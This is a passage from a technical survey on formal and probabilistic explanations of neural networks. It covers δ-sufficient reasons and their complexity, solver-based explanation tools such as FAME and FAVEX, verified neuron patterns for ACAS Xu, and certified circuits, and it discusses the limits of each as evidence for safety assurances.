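The auditor could instead accept a probability below 1. With only feature 1 fixed, the filter refuses three of the four completions, so the probability of a refusal given {1} is 3/4 if all completions are equally likely. This can support an assurance only if the assurance is of a maximum failure rate instead of no failures, and real requests occur with the assumed probabilities.

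Finally, the auditor could restrict the guarantee to a smaller domain. If that domain excludes (1,0,0), then {1} is an ordinary sufficient reason. This is acceptable when something, such as the gate described earlier, keeps the excluded requests from reaching the model, or when a separate argument covers them.

### Fixing more features can weaken the guarantee

A set S is a δ-sufficient reason for the output f(x) if

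Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call such a set "δ-relevant" and choose each free yes/no feature by a fair coin toss. When every completion has a positive probability, δ = 1 gives back the ordinary sufficient reason.

Unlike the ordinary guarantee, the probabilistic one is not monotone. An example is f = (NOT x1) OR x2 at the input (1,1), where f = 1.

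| Features held fixed | Completions that keep the output at 1 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | three of four | 3/4 |
| 1 | one of two | 1/2 |
| 2 | two of two | 1 |
| 1, 2 | one of one | 1 |

Fixing x1 at 1 lowers the probability because it excludes the completions with x1 = 0, where f equals 1 whatever x2 is. When x1 is free, these are half of all completions.

Greedy deletion can therefore return a set that isn't minimal. Suppose δ is 0.7 and the algorithm tests feature 2 first. Freeing it leaves {1}, which has probability 1/2, so the algorithm keeps feature 2. It then frees feature 1 and returns {2}. But feature 2 is no longer needed once feature 1 is free, since the empty set has probability 3/4, so {2} isn't minimal.

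A second pass would correct this mistake, but in other cases no number of passes is enough. Suppose a function of four features outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 0, x3 OR x4 if they are both 1, and x3 if they differ. For the input (1,1,1,1) and δ = 0.65, an algorithm that frees feature 4 and then feature 3 arrives at {1,2}, with probability 3/4. Freeing either remaining feature gives 5/8, which is below δ, so the algorithm stops, even though freeing both gives 11/16, which is above δ. To rule out such cases, an algorithm may have to test removing groups of features, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features.

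*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* proved that this difficulty arises even for decision trees. For any δ below 1, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every tree unless P = NP. When δ = 1, greedy deletion finds one in polynomial time.

### Searching for a small probabilistic reason

Wäldchen and colleagues study Boolean circuits, which ReLU networks can imitate exactly. They prove that deciding whether an output has a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features is NP^PP-complete for every δ in [1/2, 1). NP^PP contains questions of the form "Is there a choice such that, for most responses, something holds?" It also contains Σ₂ᵖ, so relaxing the guarantee doesn't make the search easier in the worst case. Checking a claim about 75% of completions can depend on an exact count, whereas a single counterexample is enough to refute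 a claim about all of them.

The proof starts from the problem of choosing values for k variables so that a formula is true for more than half of the settings of the other variables. An explanation can only choose which of the input's values to keep, so the proof gives each of the k variables a twin. In the input to be explained, the original has the value 0 and the twin has the value 1. The circuit's output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 unless every original agrees with its twin. Fixing the original therefore has the same effect as choosing 0 for that variable, and fixing the twin has the same effect as choosing 1.

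Part of this difficulty disappears if the auditor accepts an approximate threshold. Wäldchen and colleagues distinguish sets with probability at least δ from sets with probability below δ − γ by sampling about 2.2/γ² random completions, which gives the right answer at least two times in three. For γ = 0.01, this takes about 22,000 samples. For γ = 0.000001, the gap between 0.999999 and 0.999998, the same formula gives 2.2 trillion, although sharper methods exist for rare events (see the section on statistical certificates).

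Finding a small set remains hard even with this gap. The proof replaces each variable in a formula with an AND of new bits, for example 15 bits per variable for a formula with 300 variables. In the input to be explained, every bit is 1. Fixing a variable's 15 bits sets the variable to 1, while freeing them makes it 0 except with probability 1 in 32,768. If the formula has a solution, the auditor can fix the bits of the variables that are 1 in the solution and free the rest. This fixes at most 4,500 features and makes the formula true with probability above 99%.

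We then add a second way to produce output 1, an AND of a million further bits. If the formula has no solution, the AND is the only way to produce output 1, so any explanation that preserves the output with a probability of at least 1% must fix at least 999,994 of those bits. An algorithm that always found an explanation at most 200 times the size of the smallest would therefore reveal whether the formula has a solution.

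With more padding, the argument rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that guarantees an approximation factor of d^(1−α), for any α > 0, unless P = NP. Here d is the number of features. For 10,000 features and α = 0.01, that factor is about 9,100, while listing all the features is never off by more than a factor of 10,000. These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorem concerns how the factor grows with d.

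Kozachinskiy (2023) proved in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* that the result also holds for decision trees, under a slightly stronger assumption about the difficulty of SAT. For any positive ε, no fast algorithm can distinguish two cases for a tree with n features. In the first, some set of at most n^ε features preserves the output with probability 1 − ε. In the second, every set that preserves it with probability even ε has at least n − n^ε features. For n = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, some set of at most 10 features preserves the output 75% of the time in the first case, while preserving it even 25% of the time requires at least 9,990 features in the second. An auditor can quickly calculate the probability for a given set of features in a decision tree, so the difficulty here comes entirely from choosing the features.

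For ReLU networks, *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) extends the theorems to continuous inputs and compares three ways of filling in the free features. In the table, n is the number of features and ε is any positive number.

| Values of the free features | Finding a smallest reason | Approximation factor that is still hard to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| one fixed baseline, such as zero | NP-complete | n^(1−ε) |
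| anything within a given distance of the input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | n^(1/2−ε) |
| random values | NP^PP-hard | n^(1−ε) |

The problem in the first row resembles the search for a small locally sufficient circuit, which is also NP-complete. They note that safety-critical systems may need the strict guarantee in the second row, because a single counterexample can matter. To address the difficulty, they train a network to output a reason along with each prediction, penalizing large reasons and those that fail when other values replace the free features. Producing explanations this way takes much less computation, but training doesn't prove that any of them is sufficient, so an auditor would still have to verify each one.

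Like the hardness theorems for circuits, these results concern the size of the explanation, not whether its guarantee holds. Wäldchen and colleagues also stress that their analysis covers the worst case, and report that a heuristic they developed found small relevant sets for image classifiers.

### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Even for such a model, calculating the exact probability for a given set of features is #P-hard. But *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives a fast algorithm for a relaxed problem, in which δ may shift by a small amount ε.

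As in the exact case, the algorithm ranks the features by how strongly each supports the output. When the free features are set by coin tosses, the best set of k features is always the top k in this ranking, so the algorithm doesn't need to search through combinations. In one of the paper's examples with five features, the probability is 1/4 with no features fixed, 1/2 with the top one fixed, 7/8 with the top two and 1 with the top three. The algorithm then uses binary search to find the smallest k that reaches the threshold, estimating each probability by sampling. Sampling is unreliable only when the true probability is very close to the threshold, so the algorithm picks the threshold at random between δ − ε and δ + ε to make this unlikely.

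Greedy deletion also works for linear models when the features are independent. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that, in this case, if no single feature can be removed from a δ-sufficient reason, no group can be removed either.

Their relaxation has drawbacks for anyone who needs δ to be very close to 1. The running time grows with 1/ε², and they already describe ε = 0.1 with 500 features as computationally demanding when the algorithm may fail only 1% of the time. They also show that raising δ slightly can multiply the number of features needed by almost the square root of the total number of features.

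Another of their examples shows how much a probabilistic reason can leave out. The model has 1,000 yes/no features. The first has a weight of 1,000, each of the others has a weight of 1, and the output is 1 if the total is at least 1,250. On the input where every feature is on, a reason that guarantees the output must fix the first feature and 250 others. If only the first is fixed and the others are set by coin toss, the output stays at 1 with probability above 0.999999, because at least 250 of the other 999 will almost certainly be on. But this low probability of failure offers no protection against someone who controls the other features, because they can switch off 750 of them, which lowers the total to 1,249 and changes the output.

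### Averaging over all inputs

The strongest positive results apply to global explanations. Bassan and colleagues, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, measure a set of features by the value function

v(S) = the average over x of Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ).

S is a global δ-sufficient reason if, with probability at least δ, the model gives the same output for a randomly drawn input x and a second input z drawn to have the same values as x on S.

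The function v is provably monotone for every distribution of inputs, although the probability for a single input is not. The function (NOT x1) OR x2 shows the difference.

| Features held fixed | Probability for the input (1,1) | Average over all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/4 | 5/8 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |

Fixing x1 makes the output harder to predict for inputs with x1 = 1 and certain for inputs with x1 = 0. On average the second effect is larger. For a yes/no output, fixing one more yes/no feature t raises v by the average, over the possible values of the features in S, of

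2 · P1 · P0 · (g1 − g0)².

P1 and P0 are the probabilities that t is 1 or 0, and g1 and g0 are the probabilities that the output is 1 in those two cases. No term can be negative. For x1 in the example, v increases by 2 · 1/2 · 1/2 · (1/2 − 1)² = 1/8, from 5/8 to 3/4.

Greedy deletion therefore works again. It finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time if a fixed dataset defines the distribution and the model runs in polynomial time, as neural networks do. The corresponding local problem is NP-hard for neural networks even when the dataset contains a single input.

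Bassan and colleagues approximate the smallest explanation using two further properties, both of which require the features to be independent. The value of a sufficient reason is supermodular, which means that a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. In the table, feature 1 adds 1/8 to the empty set and 1/4 to {2}. The value of a contrastive reason measures how often the output changes when the features in S vary. It is submodular, which means that a feature adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. For this value, the table shows feature 1 adding 1/4 to the empty set and 1/8 to {2}.

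A well-known greedy algorithm for submodular problems starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that helps most. When used to find a contrastive reason, it returns a set that is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a factor on the order of ln |D|, where |D| is the number of inputs in the dataset. Bassan and colleagues call this factor a constant because they treat the dataset as fixed. They state a similar theorem for sufficient reasons, with an extra term that depends on how a feature's contribution changes as the set grows.

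These two guarantees are weaker than they look. If n yes/no features are independent and each takes both values, all 2^n combinations have positive probability, so a dataset that defines this distribution must contain all of them, which is about 10^15 inputs for 50 features. The factor of ln |D|² in the proof is then about 1.4n, which is worse than the factor of n achieved by listing all the features. The theorem also gives a more detailed bound, which can be lower.

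Another problem with the theorem for sufficient reasons is that its proof wrongly treats any feature that adds nothing on its own as redundant. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 and x2 differ, or if 20 other features are all on. Fixing both x1 and x2 gives a value very close to 1, but fixing only one of them doesn't help. Fixing any of the other 20 helps very slightly, so for δ = 0.9 the greedy algorithm adds all 20 before x1 and x2. It returns 22 features where two are enough, and the ratio grows with the number of extra features. The contrastive result and the result on greedy deletion don't rely on this step in the proof.

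### How rare behaviour escapes a high average

As explained earlier, when δ = 1 the empty set is a sufficient reason for "not B" exactly when B never occurs in the domain. With a global average and δ below 1, the empty set implies much less. If the model shows B with probability p, the two random inputs both show B with probability p² and both avoid it with probability (1 − p)², so

v(empty set) = p² + (1 − p)².

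For p = 0.000001, the value is about 0.999998. If δ is 0.99999, the empty set is a valid global explanation, even though some feature must matter, since something separates the one prompt in a million that triggers B from the others. For a prompt that triggers B, a random second prompt gives the same result only one time in a million. This barely lowers the average because such prompts have almost no weight in it.

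The value is also the same for p = 0.999999. A model that almost always shows B gets the same score as one that almost never does, because v measures only how predictable the output is.

A calculation on a dataset can also miss rare behavior. If B occurs on one prompt in a million, a random dataset of a million prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. The empty set then correctly gets a value of exactly 1 on that dataset. For neural networks, the polynomial-time algorithm compares only pairs of inputs in the dataset, so it can't detect behavior on other prompts.

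A dataset can even make an irrelevant feature look like a complete explanation. Suppose every prompt in the dataset has a unique serial number, which the model ignores. The only z that matches x on the serial number is x itself, so the serial number alone has a value of 1. Long texts have a similar problem, because a few words often identify a single prompt in a dataset.

### A thousand failures in a billion prompts

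Suppose an auditor avoids these problems and proves that a model refuses harmful requests with probability at least 0.999999, under the same distribution as the requests the model will receive. Over a billion such requests, the guarantee allows

1,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.999999) = 1,000

expected failures. The table gives the figure for other values of δ.

| Guaranteed probability | Expected failures in a billion requests, at most |
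|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10,000,000 |
| 0.9999 | 100,000 |
| 0.999999 | 1,000 |
| 0.999999999 | 1 |

Even at the maximum failure rate in the last row, the chance of at least one failure would be 63% if requests were independent. Getting that chance below 1% would require a failure rate of at most about one in 100 billion. A developer might accept a thousand failures if each were a rude reply, but not if each were a set of working instructions for a nerve agent.

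The calculation also assumes that nobody is looking for failures. An attacker who finds one failing request can send it repeatedly and share it with others, so the number of failures no longer depends on how rare such requests are. To guard against attackers, the auditor needs to know whether any failing request exists, which again requires δ = 1.

The choice of distribution can matter more than δ. The theorems about coin tosses correspond to drawing tokens at random, which mostly produces gibberish. Suppose again that the requests of interest are one in a million of all token strings. A model could then answer every harmful request among them and still satisfy δ = 0.999999, as long as it never showed B on gibberish. A probabilistic assurance therefore has to specify the distribution as carefully as an exact assurance specifies the domain.

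### From features to components

The negative results transfer easily to a network's internals. If the first layer copies each input bit into its own neuron, explaining the output with a small set of those neurons is exactly as hard as explaining it with input features. But if the explanation may include any neuron, fixing the last one is enough, because it alone determines the output. A hardness theorem for that case needs a different definition or a different proof, such as those Adolfi and colleagues give for circuits.

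Part of the positive result also transfers, because the proof that v is monotone depends only on averages of conditional probabilities. It still works if S contains facts about activations, such as which neurons are on. Learning another fact about a run can't make the output less predictable on average. But activations are usually precise decimal numbers, and two prompts rarely produce the same one, so a single neuron's value could identify each prompt in a dataset, like the serial number. The auditor would have to group the values into ranges, and the explanation would depend on the ranges chosen.

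Circuits don't fit this scheme, because patching changes the run rather than recording facts about it. In the XOR network from the section on components, the faithful circuit {v1} agrees with the full network on all inputs, but adding v2 reduces the agreement to half of them. Monotonicity fails even after averaging over all inputs, so extending the theorem to circuits would require an extra condition on the patches, such as one of those that Hadad and colleagues impose.

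Components of the same network are rarely independent, which is a further obstacle to the approximation guarantees. In the example network, v2 and v3 both copy x1. If an auditor predicts x1 from recorded activations, either node adds 1/2 to the value of the empty set, but the second adds nothing once the first is known, so the value isn't supermodular. Backup components in language models can be redundant in the same way. Supermodularity can also fail without exact copies. Bassan and colleagues give an example with two correlated features in which the model uses only the first. The second adds 0.08 to the value of the empty set and nothing to the value of the set that contains the first.

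## Solver experiments on image networks

An auditor who cannot accept a failure rate can instead restrict the domain, as most solver experiments do. They still require a sufficient reason to hold for every input in a small neighbourhood, usually all the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some radius. With pixel brightness running from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 allows only changes too faint to see.

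### Explaining inputs in larger networks

The program VeriX+ frees pixels in groups and checks each step with an exact solver, Marabou. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these checks with linear bounds, which are much quicker to compute. For each pixel, the bounds give an upper limit on how much changing it could help each rival class. FAME can free any group of pixels at once if, for every rival, these limits add up to less than the original class's lead over that rival.

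Suppose the original class can lose up to 10 points of its lead over one rival and 20 over another without being overtaken. Freeing pixel A could reduce these leads by up to 2 and 8 points, pixel B by 7 and 4, and pixel C by 3 and 3. Freeing A and C together reduces them by at most 5 and 11, so both pixels can vary. Freeing B as well would raise the maximum loss to the first rival to 12, so B stays fixed. FAME then recomputes the bounds on a more restricted domain, which often lets it free more pixels.

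Boumazouza and colleagues compared the two programs on small classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fully connected classifiers have 20 hidden neurons.

| Network | Features fixed, VeriX+ | Time, VeriX+ | Features fixed, FAME | Time, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
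| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME's reasons are valid, but they are minimal only relative to the bounds, so an exact solver can sometimes remove more pixels from them. On the convolutional MNIST network, refining FAME's reasons with VeriX+ cut their average size from 122 pixels to 114 and raised the time to 34 seconds.

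The gap is wider for deeper networks such as ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The exact method ran out of time or memory on it, while FAME took about 32 minutes per image and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels. Fixing the remaining 548 pixels guarantees the class only while each freed pixel changes by at most 2/255.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), which introduced abstraction and refinement to this problem, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues shrink the network instead. They build a smaller network such that any reason sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. If the smaller network is too crude to confirm a reason, they enlarge it step by step. Stopping early gives a valid reason that may be larger than necessary.

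De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, accept that a solver will sometimes fail to decide. Their program, FAVEX, saves time by reusing parts of earlier proofs and sorts the pixels into three groups: those it has proved irrelevant, those for which it found a change of class, and those it could not decide. Fixing every pixel outside the irrelevant group is sufficient to keep the class unchanged. They show the result for one digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, at a radius of 0.25. The ordinary explanation covers much of the image, but FAVEX found a change of class for only a few pixels, and these suggest how the digit could turn into another.

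Those pixels may not all be necessary, because FAVEX lets the undecided features vary while it tests the others. In a nine-feature example from the paper, the ordinary method proves feature 8 irrelevant with feature 7 fixed. FAVEX cannot decide feature 7, so it leaves it free and then finds that the class can change when it tests feature 8.

All these methods handle larger networks by allowing larger reasons or leaving some features undecided. None of them weakens the guarantee, so an auditor can rely on their output within the stated neighbourhood.

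### Proofs about patterns of neurons

The most safety-relevant proofs in this area concern a network that does not process images. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, takes readings such as the distance, angle and speed of another aircraft and advises a turn or reports "clear of conflict". Gopinath and colleagues studied one of its networks, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each.

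They ran 384,221 inputs through the network and trained decision trees to predict its advice from which neurons in a layer were on. Each path through a tree gives a candidate pattern, which they checked with an early verifier called Reluplex. If the verifier found a counterexample, they added more neurons to the pattern and tried again. One candidate in the fifth layer matched 109,417 inputs, all of them "clear of conflict". The verifier proved this pattern after they had added neurons twice, and the proof took about five minutes. They also proved 3,600 patterns that extend back to the input, at an average of a minute each.

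The fifth-layer pattern then helped prove that the network reports "clear of conflict" throughout a region of inputs, for example whenever the other aircraft is far away and the angles and speeds are within certain ranges. Proving that the region leads to the pattern, and that the pattern leads to the advice, can be easier than a direct proof.

| Region | Direct proof | Proof using neuron patterns |
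|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | unfinished after 12 hours | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | about 5 hours | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

This supports the earlier suggestion that a condition on hidden neurons can shorten a proof. The time savings for regions 2 and 3 are less certain than they look, because Gopinath and colleagues ran many checks in parallel and report elapsed time, not total computing time. For region 1, they had to constrain 48 neurons in the fifth layer, so the pattern that made the proof work was not a concise explanation.

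Patterns for images covered less. On a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons, one proved pattern for the digit 6 matched 3,904 training images. Of the two proved patterns for the digit 5 that extend back to the input, one matched a single training image and the other matched two.

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, looked for a single pattern of on and off neurons that covers most of a class. For each digit, they marked a neuron as on if it was on for at least 99% of that digit's training images, off if it was off for at least 99%, and left the others open. Their network had four layers of 256 neurons. Marabou proved that every possible input that follows the pattern for the digit 1, including meaningless noise, gets the label 1. Of the 1,135 test images of a 1, 959 (84%) follow the pattern, and no test image of another digit does.

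The proof depends on how strictly the neurons are chosen. If a neuron has to behave the same way on every training image, fewer neurons qualify and the pattern covers 1,124 of the test images. But with that pattern, Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels, even within a radius of 0.2 of one image.

Geng and colleagues also took seven digit images with known adversarial examples, which are slightly altered copies that the network misclassifies. With the 99% pattern as an extra condition, they proved that the network labels inputs correctly within a radius of 0.05 for all seven images and within a radius of 0.3 for six. The extra condition does not make the network more robust. The adversarial images still fool it, but the proof does not cover them because they do not follow the pattern.

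The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. Using patterns requiring only 90% agreement, the researchers proved three of seven images robust at a radius of 0.12, each against a single wrong label. Lowering the required agreement adds neurons to the pattern, so the pattern covers fewer inputs. For the digit 1, the 90% pattern covered only 126 of the 1,135 test images.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed neurons that the proofs did not need. Fixing more neurons never breaks the implication, so greedy deletion works here as it does for input features. The table shows the results for the digit 0 on the same network.

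| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% agreement, nothing removed | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Greedy deletion | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Randomised deletion | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Guessing the needed neurons from adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

Dropping 271 neurons from the condition extended the guarantee from about 70% of test images to nearly all of them. The randomised method achieved most of this gain with less than a twentieth of the verifier calls. The search keeps any neuron whose check takes longer than five minutes, so some of the 480 it kept may still be unnecessary. A condition on 480 neurons is also too large for a person to read as an explanation of what makes an image a zero.

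As with the patterns discussed earlier, checking whether an image follows the pattern usually requires running the network on it, which already gives the network's label. The proof also certifies only that label, which can differ from the true one. The 2022 paper shows an image that follows a verified pattern for the digit 1 but is labeled 7 in the dataset.

Verification did not scale to VGG-19, a larger image classifier whose fully connected layers contain 8,192 neurons. The 2024 paper estimated patterns for five classes without proving them. On average, a pattern covered about 40% of its class's training images, and together the patterns rejected every adversarial image in the tests. A proved pattern would have to reject all misclassified images, but these patterns were tested only against the attacks that Geng and colleagues tried.

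### Checking a circuit against its model

The patterns record what neurons do in an ordinary run, but a circuit claim involves two computations, the full model's and the patched circuit's. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the two into the single larger network described earlier. For input-robustness, both halves receive the same input.

The small network from the first section shows why the two halves of the paired network need a shared input. Within a distance of 1 from (1,1,3), the score for class 1 ranges from 2 to 8, both in the full network and in the circuit {h1} with h2 patched to zero. These ranges alone do not rule out a difference of 6 between the two scores. But h2 is zero throughout this neighbourhood, so the scores are equal on every input, and the paired network makes it possible to prove this.

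For patching-robustness, one half runs the full model on a varying input z and passes the activations of the components outside the circuit to the other half, which runs the circuit on the fixed image x. The verifier compares the result with the model's original output on x. Testing both properties together takes two copies of the model and one of the circuit, so the verifier must handle a network up to three times as large as the original.

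The search for a circuit greedily deletes components, starting with the last layer and working back. A standard version removes a component if the circuit still matches the model on the sampled images without it. The certified version removes it only if the verifier proves that the match holds throughout the neighbourhood.

### How often sampled circuits failed

Hadad and colleagues ran both versions on four networks: a small digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier, ResNet-2B and TaxiNet, which uses runway images to produce a control value for a taxiing aircraft. Each search used three images that the network handled well. For the three classifiers, these images came from a single class. The researchers patched the components outside the circuit with zeros. They counted a sampled circuit as robust if the verifier could afterwards prove that it matches the model throughout the neighbourhood.

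| Network | Components | Radius | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s |

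(The paper gives 31 neurons for MNIST in some places, but the layers have 13, 11 and 10 neurons, which add up to 34.)

All the certified circuits were robust by construction, because the search rejects any removal that the verifier can't prove safe. Most sampled circuits failed under changes too small to see, and on MNIST only about one in five was robust. The verifier could not reach a verdict on 1% to 5% of the sampled circuits, and these robustness rates exclude them.

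The comparison somewhat favors certification, because the sampled version tested each removal on only three images. A search that also tried random or adversarial changes to those images would probably have found more robust circuits with little extra computation. An auditor could also run the quick search first and verify only the final circuit. A circuit that passes has the same guarantee as one certified at every step.

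A circuit's robustness depends on more than how many components it keeps. In one traffic-sign example, a sampled circuit of 35 filters failed while a certified circuit of 26 passed. On average, the certified circuits for traffic signs were less than one filter larger than the sampled ones.

Larger neighbourhoods make the task much harder. The table shows the effect on MNIST.

| Radius | Robust, sampled | Size, certified (of 34) |
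|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 |
| 0.009 | 25.3% | 15.8 |
| 0.010 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| 0.050 | 0% | 28.8 |

At a radius of 0.05, the certified circuit contains most of the network, so it no longer identifies a small part responsible for the output. For TaxiNet, this happened at a radius of 0.01, where certified circuits kept an average of 7.9 of its 8 filters. Some of this growth may come from the verifier rather than the network, because the search has to keep a component whenever a check is inconclusive. On CIFAR-10, the search averaged 41 seconds per filter, close to the verifier's limit of 45 seconds for each search.

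The tolerances are also loose. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 circuits only had to keep the correct class's logit within 2 of the model's. If the other logits stay the same, a shift of 2 changes the odds of that class by a factor of about 7. The tolerance for traffic signs was 5, or a factor of about 150.

Hadad and colleagues therefore tried other criteria on MNIST. When the circuit had to preserve at least half of the correct class's original lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons, and the certified ones averaged 12.0. When no logit could differ by more than 4, only 6% of the sampled circuits were robust, and the certified ones kept an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons. Both the failure rate and the size of the certified circuits thus depend heavily on the criterion for matching the model.

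### Varying the patches

In the patching experiments, the image stays fixed while the activations outside the circuit take every combination of values that some nearby image produces. Hadad and colleagues compared certified circuits with circuits found by patching in zeros or average activations.

| Network | Radius | Tolerance | Zero patching: size, robust | Mean patching: size, robust | Size, certified | Time, certified |
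|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1, 46.4% | 64.1, 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 s |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0, 58.0% | 19.2, 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 s |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6, 38.0% | 33.4, 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8, 57.1% | 5.4, 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 s |

The CIFAR-10 percentages are the least certain because they exclude the 31% of cases that timed out. The true rate for zero patching could be anywhere from about 32% to 63%, depending on how those cases would have turned out. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits also contain 91% of the filters, so as explanations they omit very little.

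On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than the others, although they had to pass for infinitely many patches. This makes sense because setting a neuron to zero can move it far from its normal value, while patching in its value from a nearly identical image hardly changes it. At a radius of zero, the patches would equal the original activations, and even an empty circuit would pass. Certified circuits had 11.3 neurons at a radius of 0.005 and 23.2 at 0.05. A certified circuit may therefore be small because the patches barely changed anything, not because the other components are unimportant.

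### Searching for the smallest circuit

Greedy deletion can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary, so Hadad and colleagues also searched for the smallest one using the blocking sets described earlier. Their algorithm works in rounds, removing single components, then pairs, then groups of three, and it skips groups that contain a blocking set it has already found. After each round, it uses the verifier to check whether the smallest set containing at least one component from every blocking set found so far is a valid circuit.

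The earlier example with backups shows the steps. The behaviour occurs if h3 is on or if h1 and h2 are both on. With all three on, no single removal stops the behaviour, so the first round finds no blocking sets. With nothing to hit, the smallest hitting set is empty, and it fails the check. The second round finds {h1, h3} and {h2, h3}. The smallest set that hits both is {h3}, which passes, so the search returns it as a one-component circuit.

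For 34 neurons, there are 6,579 groups of up to three, and each needs its own check unless the algorithm can skip it. The checks in a round are independent, so Hadad and colleagues ran them in parallel on 14 processors, with a limit of 30 seconds per check. In some cases the resulting set passed the check, which, if the test is monotonic, proves that no smaller circuit exists. In others its size gave only a lower bound, which some of the circuits found by greedy deletion matched.

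The computation this method requires would grow quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form about 498,000 groups of up to three. Even if a verifier could check each group in 30 seconds, 14 processors would need about 12 days for a single input.

### Many explanations of one network

A certificate shows that a circuit matches the model, but not that it is the only one that does. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues tested uniqueness in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They trained small networks on Boolean functions, which are simple enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

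The experiments followed two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what its parts compute. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for parts of the network whose activations correspond to its steps. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. The first produced the competing circuits mentioned earlier, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. With the second, several algorithms fitted the same network, and one algorithm could fit different parts of it.

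Two explanations of a network that computes XOR can conflict. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is on and then excludes the case where both are. Another checks for "x1 without x2" and "x2 without x1" and accepts either. The two always give the same output but use different intermediate steps. If both pass the usual tests on a network, an auditor can't tell from those tests which steps the network performs.

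This is a serious problem for understanding but, as argued earlier, it does not weaken an assurance that covers only outputs in a verified domain. The assurance is weakened if an auditor uses the explanation to predict outputs outside that domain. For example, the circuit {h1} matches the small network exactly near (1,1,3) but chooses a different class on (0,4,0). An auditor who took {h1} to be the mechanism would predict the wrong class for that input, even though the original certificate was correct.

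### From image neighbourhoods to safety

The certified neighbourhoods contain very few images that anyone would encounter. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label, and even the closest pairs were much further apart than 0.05. A neighbourhood of radius 0.01 around an MNIST image therefore contains no other image of the same digit from the dataset. The guarantees for the circuits that Hadad and colleagues certified on MNIST cover faint alterations of three images, not how the network recognises the digit in general.

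Language models make the domain harder to define. Changing every pixel slightly gives almost the same picture, but a small change to a token's internal representation usually doesn't correspond to any text. A reworded harmful request can also be far from the original by any such measure of distance. A proof about a neighbourhood would need another argument to cover the rewordings.

The networks are also small. The circuit experiments involved at most 72 components, and the largest network for which Geng and colleagues report proofs had 2,568 ReLUs. FAVEX handled about 230,000 ReLUs, but it explains inputs, not internals. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale as verifiers improve, but describe transformers as a major remaining challenge for verification. Faster verifiers would help with model size but would not by themselves provide a useful domain.

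Even a perfect circuit certificate would show only that the circuit agrees with the model. If a model gives instructions for making a nerve agent, a circuit that reliably gives the same instructions is faithful. To conclude that a behaviour cannot occur, an auditor also has to prove that the circuit does not produce it, with enough margin to cover the tolerance. If the tolerance is 2 on every logit, the circuit's safe output must lead by more than 4 throughout the domain for the guarantee to carry over to the model.

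The ACAS Xu proofs come closer to a safety assurance because they establish what the network must advise throughout a region that engineers can describe using distances, angles and speeds. They were possible because the network has only a handful of inputs, each with a physical meaning, and because someone could specify the correct advice in advance.

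## Proofs and verified circuits in transformers

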